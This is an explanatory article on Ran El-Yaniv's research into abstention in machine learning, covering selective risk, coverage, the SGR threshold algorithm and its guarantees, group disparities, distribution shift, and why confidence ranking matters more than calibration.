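# Ran El-Yaniv's case for abstention as a tool for reliable AI deployment

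## What it means for a model to abstain, and why El-Yaniv argues for it

In machine learning, a model abstains when it returns "don't know" instead of a prediction. Engineers have studied abstention since the 1950s, mostly under the name "reject option", because a classifier that can skip doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes on the rest. For instance, a machine that reads postcodes can pass a smudged digit to a clerk.

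Ran El-Yaniv is a professor of computer science at the Technion. Since 2010 he has published technical papers on when a model should abstain and what can be guaranteed about the answers it still gives. His case for abstention comes from these papers, most of them written with his students, especially Yair Wiener and Yonatan Geifman. He also co-founded the AI company Deci and was its chief scientist. NVIDIA bought Deci in 2024, and by June 2025 he was on leave from the university and a senior director at NVIDIA, according to ACRC's *On Entrepreneurship, Academia, and Deep Learning* (2025), the notice for a talk at the Technion.

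### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call a model that may abstain a selective classifier. They define it as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier that predicts a label for every input x, and g is a selection function that determines whether the model gives that prediction. In their definition, g(x) can also be the probability that the model answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the simpler form, in which g is either 1 or 0. The model returns its prediction f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0.

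Two quantities describe how well the pair does. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers:

$$\phi(f,g)=E[g(x)]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs on which it answers:

$$R(f,g)=\frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}$$

In these formulas, y is the true label, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the inputs and labels that the model will receive. Nobody knows that average exactly, so in practice one estimates coverage and selective risk by counting on a labelled sample. Dividing by coverage makes selective risk an average over only the predictions the model doesn't withhold. A model that answers one question in a hundred, and gets it right, has a selective risk of zero, so neither selective risk nor coverage means much without the other.

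The usual way to build g is to attach a confidence score to each prediction and answer only when the score reaches some threshold. Moving the threshold up or down gives a different pair of coverage and risk each time, and the plot of all these pairs is the risk-coverage curve. Ten made-up predictions, sorted from most to least confident, are enough to draw one:

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage if the model answers down to this rank | Selective risk |
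|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The model starts with three errors in ten predictions. Dropping the least confident prediction removes an error, and the risk falls to two in nine. Dropping the next one removes a correct answer, so the risk rises to two in eight. Abstention therefore helps only to the extent that the errors are near the bottom of the confidence ranking. The confident mistake at rank 5 is the hardest to remove, because doing so means withholding six of the ten predictions, three of them correct.

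### Pricing a rejection or fixing the risk

Someone still has to choose where in the list the model should start abstaining. The oldest approach is to assign a weight to each outcome. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines that read characters blurred by bad printing and device noise. He looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, given preset weights for the consequences of each decision. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then worked out the best rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

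In the simplest version an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the most probable label for an input has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs d, so the model should answer when 1 − p is below d and abstain when it is above. Over all inputs the average cost is

$$d\,(1-\phi)+R\,\phi$$

On the ten predictions above, if the penalty d for each rejection is 0.3, giving four answers has the lowest average loss, at 0.18 per input against 0.19 for giving seven. If d is 0.4, giving seven answers has the lowest, at 0.22 against 0.24 for giving four. A small change in d, which is hard to determine precisely, therefore moves coverage from 40% to 70%. A curve from a real dataset would be smoother than one from ten predictions, but the best coverage would still depend on d.

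Geifman and El-Yaniv object to this model on practical grounds. They accept that it works well when one can quantify the costs, and then invite the reader to imagine setting them for a self-driving system: how many needless handovers to the driver is one wrong manoeuvre worth? Their alternative is to name a tolerable error rate r* and ask for as many answers as possible within it:

$$\max\ \phi(f,g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(f,g)\le r^*$$

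The ten-prediction model gives seven answers with a limit of 15% and four with a limit of 10%. Setting the limit doesn't require anyone to assign a value to a withheld answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener credit this formulation to a 2005 paper by Tadeusz Pietraszek, along with the reverse version, in which one fixes the coverage and minimises the risk. The reverse version suits a hospital or factory where a few human experts handle the cases the classifier rejects and can only take so many a day. Chow's 1957 abstract already mentions minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener thought the question of which formulation is right was ill-defined, because the answer depends on the application. They proposed charting the whole risk-coverage curve so that users could apply whichever criterion fits.

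In theory, the choice among these formulations matters less than the contrast between them suggests. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that when the underlying probabilities are known, all the formulations lead to the same kind of rule: compute the expected loss of answering each input, answer when it is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and if necessary choose at random, with a set probability, on the boundary. Only the threshold differs. Choosing a 1% error limit therefore also implicitly sets the loss assigned to abstaining. The threshold is at or above the error limit because easy inputs lower the average, so a model held to 1% error overall may answer some borderline inputs on which its chance of error is 10%.

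The practical argument still stands. Franc and colleagues themselves note that a rejection cost is difficult to define when errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. A regulator or hospital can state an error limit and check whether it is met. Setting that limit is still a value judgement, but a more convenient one to make.

### How far the risk can fall: answering without error

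The 2010 paper sets the tolerable risk at zero, the extreme case of the fixed-risk idea. A model can reach zero risk by never answering, so El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether it could do so and still be guaranteed to answer a decent share of inputs.

On noise-free problems, a model that can abstain can sometimes guarantee that every answer it gives is correct. "Noise-free" means that some unknown rule labels every input correctly and that this rule belongs to the set of hypotheses F from which the learner chooses. After seeing m labelled examples, the learner discards every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. The remaining hypotheses are called the version space. The learner may use any of them as its classifier f, but it answers only on inputs where they all give the same label. Those answers are correct because the true rule is always among the remaining hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener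 call this the consistent selective strategy.

No other strategy that guarantees zero error can cover more. If another strategy answers on an input where two rules that fit the training data disagree, its answer is wrong under one of them, and either could be the true rule.

The price in coverage depends on how many hypotheses there are. For a finite set F, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

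$$\phi(f,g)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|F|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where |F| is the number of hypotheses and |X| the number of possible inputs. Take 100 hypotheses, a larger number of possible inputs, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01: the model answers on at least 92.6% of inputs and never errs. With 1,000 hypotheses and the same data the guarantee shrinks to about 30%, and with 10,000 it is empty. Ordinary learning, where the model must always answer, pays only for the logarithm of |F|. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the harsher dependence is no artefact of their proof, since there are problems on which the strategy does about that badly.

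With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can disappear. Their counterexample uses straight-line classifiers and inputs spread along two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many training points lie on an arc, a new point between two neighbours lies slightly beyond the straight segment joining them, so some line that fits all the training data separates it from the training points on its arc. The lines that fit the training data therefore give conflicting labels to practically every new input, and coverage is zero.

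The rejected share shrinks faster for some more favorable distributions. If the inputs come from a fixed mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in d dimensions, it shrinks roughly as (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the sample size. This is a strong result for two or three features, but with ten features the exponent is already 100, and the formula gives no useful guarantee at any realistic sample size.

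The strategy is easy to run for linear classifiers because it doesn't require listing every classifier that fits the training data. To decide about a new input, one adds it to the training set with a positive label and checks whether a linear classifier can still separate the two classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If both versions are separable, the training data don't determine the label and the model abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener distinguish this from putting a threshold on a confidence score, which they describe as a commonly used heuristic. El-Yaniv's later work on deep networks relies on that heuristic.

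### What noise takes away

Real data are usually noisy. Two patients with identical test results may have different diagnoses, and then no rule based on those results can be right about both. The unanimity argument fails here because its first step is to discard every hypothesis that makes a mistake on the training data. With noisy data, even the best available hypothesis makes mistakes, so the learner discards it too, and perhaps all the others. In their 2011 follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener concede that in the worst case no hypothesis reaches zero error on any part of the input space.

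They settle for the weaker aim of doing as well as the best hypothesis in the set on the inputs where the model answers. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error, gathers all those whose training error is nearly as low, and answers only where the whole group agrees. With high probability, the group contains the hypothesis with the lowest true error, so the model gives the same answers as that hypothesis on the inputs it accepts. Under certain conditions on the noise and on how quickly near-best hypotheses come to agree, the model rejects a smaller share of inputs as the training set grows. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) later developed the same aim in a full journal article, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*.

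This guarantee compares the selective classifier with the best hypothesis and doesn't limit the classifier's error rate. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a fifth of the accepted inputs, the classifier is too, and the theorem still holds. A hospital would learn that it could not have chosen a better hypothesis for those patients, but not what its error rate is.

The 2011 paper also derives a practical score from the theory, the disbelief index. To score an input, one retrains the model while forcing it to give that input the opposite label, and measures how much the training error rises. The smaller the rise, the weaker the data's support for the original label, and the earlier the input should be rejected. El-Yaniv and Wiener tested the index on six small medical datasets, using 100 training cases at a time and averaging over 500 repetitions. Their model was a linear support vector machine,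 a standard classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. The index beat the usual score, distance from the decision boundary, on five datasets and matched it on the sixth, hepatitis. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual score did not bring the error below 8% at any rejection rate, while with the disbelief index the error fell steadily to zero as rejections increased.

So the choice of score can determine whether a low error rate is reachable. But the index is slow to compute because every new input requires retraining, and the experiments also retrained on eleven resampled training sets. This is tolerable with 100 cases and a linear model but would be impractical for a deep network. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore turned to scores that a trained network produces with little or no extra computation, chiefly its largest softmax output, the number it assigns to the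 class it predicts.

### The argument in four premises

With deep networks the case also becomes explicitly one about deployment. El-Yaniv nowhere sets it out as a numbered argument, but the 2017 paper contains all the parts:

1. Predictive models will go on making errors.
2. A confidence score can pick out many of those errors in advance.
3. By rejecting inputs with low scores, one can guarantee a chosen error rate on the rest.
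4. A rejected case can go to someone or something safer.

If all four hold, a model too error-prone to be trusted on every input may still be fit for use on some. In *Uncertainty Estimation and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, slides on doctoral work under El-Yaniv, Geifman states more bluntly than the joint papers do that safe deployment requires an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty and a means of rejection.

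Geifman and El-Yaniv give a reason in passing for the first premise, that the systems in use are sometimes wrong. They write that we cannot rely on the arrival of a "singularity" in which AI is superhuman, and so must manage with ordinary machine learning, "which sometimes errs". But the premise doesn't depend on whether superhuman systems arrive, because a system can be better than any person at a task and still make mistakes.

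The second and third premises are empirical and mathematical, and most of the technical work goes into supporting them. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. When they set an error limit of 1%, the network still answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

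The fourth premise is an assumption about the world around the model, and no theorem in these papers bears on it. It is also where the 2017 paper's own examples come apart:

- In driving, the network would disengage in advance and alert the human driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time".
- In medicine, human experts would handle the rejected cases.
- In investment, one would pick only the most certain of a great many opportunities.
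- A robotic sales representative, which the authors call a more futuristic case, could do serious harm by trying to answer questions it does not fully understand.

Abstaining is easiest in investment, because no one has to take over a skipped trade and it costs at most a missed profit. A doctor can usually look at a rejected scan later the same day, provided there are enough doctors to handle the rejections. Abstaining is much harder in driving, because the car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong. "Don't know" is a safe output only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it.

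## How an error rate can be guaranteed, and what the guarantee leaves out

A threshold that kept errors to 1% on a few thousand labelled examples may do worse on the next few thousand, because part of its success was luck. Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), the algorithm in Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper, allows for that luck.

The user supplies a trained classifier f, a confidence function, a target risk r* and a failure probability δ. The user also needs m labelled examples that the network has not trained on, the calibration sample. SGR leaves the classifier as it is and only looks for a threshold. The promise is

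$$\Pr_{S_m}\{R(f,g)>r^*\}<\delta$$

where S_m is the calibration sample. The probability concerns which examples happened to land in that sample. With δ = 0.001, fewer than one sample in a thousand would lead to a threshold whose true selective risk is above r*. Someone holding one of those unlucky samples would have no way of telling.

### The search for a threshold

The algorithm has five steps:

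1. Sort the m examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold. Count the n examples at or above it and the e errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate from n and e.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Do this k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the remaining range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

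The bound in step 3 is the b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were higher, that probability would be below δ/k. The bound could be wrong at any of the k trial thresholds, so each gets an equal share of δ.

If the confidence function ranks predictions badly, the search may find no threshold that meets the target r*. It then returns a bound above r*, so the user has to check the bound.

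### What a promise costs in labelled examples

When the accepted examples contain no errors, the equation reduces to

$$b=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{k}\right)^{1/n}$$

The first four predictions in the earlier list of ten were correct, but with δ = 0.001 and k = 4, they show only that the risk is below 87%. With 5,000 labelled examples, k is 13, and guaranteeing a 1% risk requires 943 accepted examples with no errors, or about 1,200 with one error.

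These figures would be much worse without the exact binomial formula. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, to measure how reliable an estimate of selective risk is. With that bound, the same 1% guarantee would take about 50,800 examples without an error.

Cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of examples the model must answer without error from 943 to only about 1,630. Lowering r* has a larger effect, because that number is roughly ln(k/δ)/r*. Guaranteeing a risk of 0.01% takes about 97,400 examples (k = 17). Only accepted examples count, so a model that answers half its inputs would need nearly 200,000 labelled ones. The labels must also be correct, since a mislabelled example looks like an error.

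Even then, a risk of 0.01% allows a hundred wrong answers in every million. A business that learns the true outcome of millions of cases a year could collect a sample that large, but a hospital dealing with a rare disease could not. The lowest error rate the hospital could guarantee might be one or two percent, which may be acceptable when a doctor reviews the answers but is high for a system that acts alone.

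### The 2017 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three image collections, using the largest softmax output as the confidence score and δ = 0.001 throughout. They split each collection's validation images in half, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. Each half held about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 25,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "Top-5" means that an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

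| Task | Network | Risk limit | Test coverage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

The test error stayed within the limit every time. Coverage varied widely with task difficulty, and at a 2% limit on ImageNet top-1 the network abstained on about three-quarters of the images. The networks date from the mid-2010s, and a more accurate one would answer more at the same limit.

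The stated confidence of 99.9% is harder to accept. In the CIFAR-10 row, the network made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted calibration images, and Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%. Their own equation gives about 1.5%. If the true risk were exactly 1%, a sample of that size would contain 31 errors or fewer about one time in nine, but 99.9% confidence allows at most one time in a thousand. For ImageNet top-5 at 2%, the equation gives about 2.3%. Rounding can't explain these gaps. The experiments are good evidence that the thresholds worked on fresh images, but following the equation would have required stricter thresholds, and the networks would have answered fewer inputs.

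Geifman and El-Yaniv also ran SGR with six or seven risk limits per task without dividing δ among them, though they note that this correction is easy to add. Anyone who tries several limits and keeps the most attractive result needs this correction.

### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data

The proof of the guarantee starts with a single fixed threshold. The calibration examples accepted at that threshold are a random sample of the inputs the model would accept in use, so the binomial bound fails with probability below δ/k. The search tries k thresholds, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is below δ.

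But SGR takes its thresholds from the calibration sample instead of fixing them in advance, and each one after the first depends on how many errors the sample showed at the previous ones. A different sample would have led the search through different thresholds, and it could have ended at almost any of the 5,000 examples. So the 13 thresholds it tested are not the only ones where the sample could have given a misleading error rate.

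The gap is often harmless. Suppose the user lists the candidate thresholds before seeing the sample, and the true risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. If the search wrongly fails a good threshold, it moves up to stricter ones, which are also good, so it can no longer pass a bad one. When the search first passes a bad threshold, all its earlier decisions must therefore have been correct. Correct decisions depend only on the true risks, so the user could in principle have listed the thresholds tested up to that point before seeing the sample. There are at most k of them, so dividing δ by k is enough.

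Real risk curves don't always fall steadily. Without that assumption, the safe course is to divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could reach. With 5,000 thresholds, the number of error-free examples required rises from 943 to 1,535, but the method remains usable.

Researchers still use the original version. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates its guarantee for automatic data labelling. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. That paper states the binomial bound for a fixed threshold, then runs the same adaptive search.

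*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by fixing the list of candidate thresholds in advance. It assumes that each candidate's risk is too high, and certifies a candidate only if the calibration data give strong enough evidence against that assumption. Dividing δ by the number of candidates allows for testing many of them, but it is more efficient to test them in a fixed order, strictest first, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ however long the list is.

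Fixed-order testing reduces the number of flawless examples needed from 943 to 688, so closing the gap can even save data. The method's weakness is that very strict thresholds accept few examples. If the first threshold tested accepts too few to pass any test, the procedure stops with nothing certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images in their ImageNet experiment, which had a 15% error limit and 5,000 calibration images. *SIFT* (2026), which uses SGR for a detector that checks the written reasoning of language models, also assumes a predetermined list of thresholds, though its version of the guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity.

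Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the expected error within the limit, averaged over calibration samples as well as inputs. It has no δ, and one unlucky calibration sample can still produce a bad threshold. The original method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but selective risk can rise, as it did in the list of ten predictions. Angelopoulos writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) that the method "can fail arbitrarily badly" in such cases.

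Angelopoulos's remedy is to estimate how much the risk would change if one example left the calibration sample, and to tighten the limit by that amount. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative. The correction is an estimate, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof of its reliability to future work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead bounds the extra risk that comes from searching among candidates, and shows that this risk grows only with the logarithm of their number. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets targets for the acceptance rate and the risk together.

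A guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples is reasonable for a company that calibrates hundreds of models and can tolerate a few bad ones. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for years has more reason to want a small δ.

### An average can hide a group

Selective risk is an average over all accepted patients, so a model can meet a 1% limit and still be wrong about half of a group that makes up 2% of those patients, provided it makes no other errors.

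Abstaining can widen such differences. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard networks on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right label, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised the second-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%, but the worst group's only from 65% to 75%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the network was wrong more often on the photographs in that group about which it was more confident.

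One of the five tasks was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed or treated. As coverage fell, accuracy for this group sometimes rose and sometimes dropped.

Jones and colleagues also explain when abstention backfires. They count confidence as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and look at how these values are distributed within a group. If the distribution is symmetric and has one of many common shapes, such as a bell curve, a stricter threshold helps the group when the network starts out right about more than half of it and hurts the group when the network starts out right about less than half.

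Before adding abstention, they therefore trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell, though small gaps remained on two datasets. Group DRO requires knowing each training example's group, which often nobody has recorded.

Another option is to guarantee the error rate for each group. Learn then Test can control several risks at once by certifying a threshold only if it passes for all of them, and those risks could include each group's selective risk. The calibration sample would need group labels and enough accepted examples from every group. With a 1% limit and δ = 0.001, that means at least 688 per group, even if the network makes no errors. When a network is confidently wrong about some group, no threshold will pass, so the developer at least learns of the problem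 before deployment. Angelopoulos's 2026 paper also corrects predictions for overlapping groups, by race and sex, in data on reoffending, but that method removes average bias from the predictions and doesn't limit the error rate among accepted cases.

### When the inputs change

The guarantee also assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. A hospital that buys a new scanner may break that assumption. Inputs of a kind the network never learned are especially damaging because every answer to them is wrong. If they make up 2% of the accepted inputs, a 1% error rate rises to about 3%.

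El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 zero-error strategy is safer when the inputs shift. Because it requires unanimity, a shift on noise-free problems can reduce its coverage but cannot cause errors, as long as the same rule still determines the labels. A confidence threshold protects against such a shift only if unfamiliar inputs happen to get low scores.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with images from classes outside that set. For each network, they ranked the unknown classes by the average confidence the network gave them, and used this ranking to build tests at eleven levels of difficulty. They then measured how often the network gave an image from a known class a higher score than one from an unknown class.

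At the hardest level, the networks did little better than chance, partly because this level is designed to contain the unknown classes about which each network is most confident. But every network tested had such classes. All 525 networks labelled more than half of the pictures of Viceroy butterflies as Monarchs, a known class that looks almost the same. Most other unknown classes were hard for some networks and easy for others, so a developer can't rely on a general list of dangerous classes. Galil and colleagues suggest that medical users should look at the hardest level, while the middle level may matter more for an entertainment app.

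Another of El-Yaniv's responses is to monitor the stream of inputs instead of judging each one alone. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) adapt SGR to guarantee coverage instead of risk. For a chosen coverage, the algorithm finds a threshold and a lower bound on the share of inputs that should clear it. The monitor uses ten such thresholds and raises an alarm when the shares in a window of recent inputs fall too far below their bounds. The 18 methods that Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compare on 44 datasets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* also aim at a fixed coverage, but their threshold is usually a percentile taken from held-out data, with no margin for sampling error.

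This requires no labels, a large practical advantage over checking the error rate directly. With ResNet-50 and windows of 50 images, the detector gave a shifted window a higher alarm score than an unshifted one 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the best rival method. In a simulation with a million reference examples, the detector took under a thousandth of a second per check, while that rival took 95 seconds.

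But the detector reacts only when the network becomes less confident. If new inputs make the network confidently wrong, more of them clear the thresholds and the detector does not flag the change. The proof also treats the thresholds as independent of the sample they come from, the same shortcut as in the 2017 paper.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that no method can guarantee both accuracy and full coverage under every possible shift, so one must either assume something about the shift or abstain on some inputs. It credits a 2020 framework, PQ learning, with showing that abstention overcomes this difficulty when a learner trains on one distribution and faces another. In a related approach, testable distribution shift, the learner may reject all the new data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution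 shift* (2026) gives a practical reason for abstaining. Under shift, intervals that are guaranteed to usually contain the true value can become too wide to help an engineer decide anything.

Other recent work updates the guarantee while the model is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and adjusts the abstention rule as partial feedback arrives. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes an upper bound on the selective risk within a window of recent inputs that stays valid however often one checks it. The computation requires true labels for randomly chosen inputs from the window, so someone has to keep supplying correct answers for as long as the model is in use.

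## Why ranking matters more than calibration when a model may abstain

SGR lets a model give more answers within an error limit when the model's confidence score is better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Engineers often judge confidence by calibration instead, which requires that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, and *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an extreme example.

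### Two models for picking stocks

Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, including the wrong ones. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Calibration error (ECE), lower is better | 0 | 0.4 |
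| Ranking (AUROC), higher is better | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0% | 40% |

To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Model A's predictions all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. Model B's predictions fall into two bins. It is right on every prediction made with confidence 0.6 and wrong on every prediction made with confidence 0.4. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in both bins, so its ECE is 0.4.

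An investor using Model B can set the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, trade only on the 40% of predictions above it and never be wrong. No threshold helps with Model A, because every prediction has the same score and a 5% chance of failure.

Model B's bad calibration is also easy to repair. Anyone with a few labelled examples can replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which brings the ECE to zero. No formula applied to Model A's scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because the scores are all the same. This is the best reason to put ranking first when a model may abstain.

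Still, the example overstates Model B's advantage. Model B has a higher error rate than Model A above 42% coverage. Under Chow's method of penalizing rejections, Model B has the lower total penalty only when the penalty for a skipped trade is less than a twelfth of the penalty for a wrong one. That is plausible for an investor with thousands of shares to choose from, but not for a hospital that would have to find doctors for 60% of its patients.

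Calibration also matters to anyone who sets the threshold from the model's stated probabilities. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.3, Chow's rule is to answer when the probability of being right is above 0.7, and Model B would never answer. Choosing the threshold on labelled examples, as SGR does, avoids this problem.

Galil and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, weather forecasting without the option to abstain. AUROC and selective risk are irrelevant there, and ECE is a better test. A farmer who hears that the chance of frost is 30% needs that number to be accurate, not just higher than the number for a warmer night.

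### The study of 523 networks

The same paper compares 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories, using softmax response as the confidence score. Their AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. The best networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. One reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst AUROC, did not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

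EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer, but ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%. A developer who needed 95% accuracy and picked the network with the higher overall accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Galil and El-Yaniv had also found in 2021 that an attacker can corrupt a network's confidence without reducing its accuracy.

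Of the training methods compared, distillation improved ranking and calibration the most. In distillation, a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network, its teacher. It helped even when the teacher was much worse on both measures, and Galil and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Monte Carlo dropout takes more computation because it runs the network many times with random parts switched off and combines the results. With 30 runs per image, it lowered the AUROC of all eleven networks tested.

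Galil and colleagues also could not explain why some vision transformers did so well. The same kind of network produced much poorer rankings when trained with other recipes, and neither extra training data nor more elaborate image augmentation accounted for the difference. The only possible explanation left was a larger batch size, which they thought was too small a change to account for the gap.

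Across all 523 networks, AUROC and ECE had a rank correlation of −0.44, so better ranking tended to go with lower calibration error. Within families of similar networks, the correlation could be strong in either direction, at −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers. Someone who chose the better calibrated of two XCiT networks would therefore usually get the one that ranks worse.

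### Why temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling is a standard way to repair calibration after training. Galil and colleagues fitted it to their networks on 5,000 images, tested it on 45,000, and found that it usually improved ranking too. This is surprising because the method is meant to correct the size of the scores.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T first. The predicted class doesn't change, because the largest logit is still the largest, but its score becomes

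$$s_T=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(z_{\max}-z_k)/T}}$$

where z_k is the logit of class k and z_max is the largest logit. The score depends on how far every other class trails the winner, and T determines how much the distant ones count.

Changing the temperature T can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose one input has logits (2, 1, −10), so only one class is close to the top class, trailing it by one point. Another has logits (2, 0, 0), so two classes trail by two points each. At T = 1 the top scores are 0.731 and 0.787, so the second input ranks higher. At T = 2 they are 0.622 and 0.576, so the first ranks higher. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.44, above which two classes trailing by two points lower the top score more than one class trailing by one point.

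On ImageNet, a network assigns probability to 999 classes besides the one it predicts. Hundreds of these may each be very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. A temperature below 1 shrinks their share faster than that of the likelier alternatives, which may be why the networks whose ranking improved tended to be those with a fitted temperature below 1. Networks with a temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence, tended to rank their predictions less well afterwards. Temperature scaling chooses the temperature that makes the probabilities fit the labels, so any gain in ranking is a side effect, and a developer who plans to let a model abstain should compare its AUROC before and after scaling.

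With only two classes, a network's confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so temperature scaling can't change how it ranks inputs by confidence. A network that labels scans as healthy or diseased will rank them in the same order after scaling as before.

The same is true of methods that adjust only the final score, for any number of classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that applying an increasing function to that score doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. The model then accepts the same inputs at each level of coverage and makes the same mistakes on them. Sorting scores into a few bins is worse, because inputs in the same bin are tied and the model chooses among them effectively at random.

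Rabanser and Papernot also found less benefit from temperature scaling than Galil and colleagues did. On CIFAR-100, with three kinds of network, it clearly reduced calibration error but barely changed selective performance. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selective performance the most, because it can change how the inputs are ranked.

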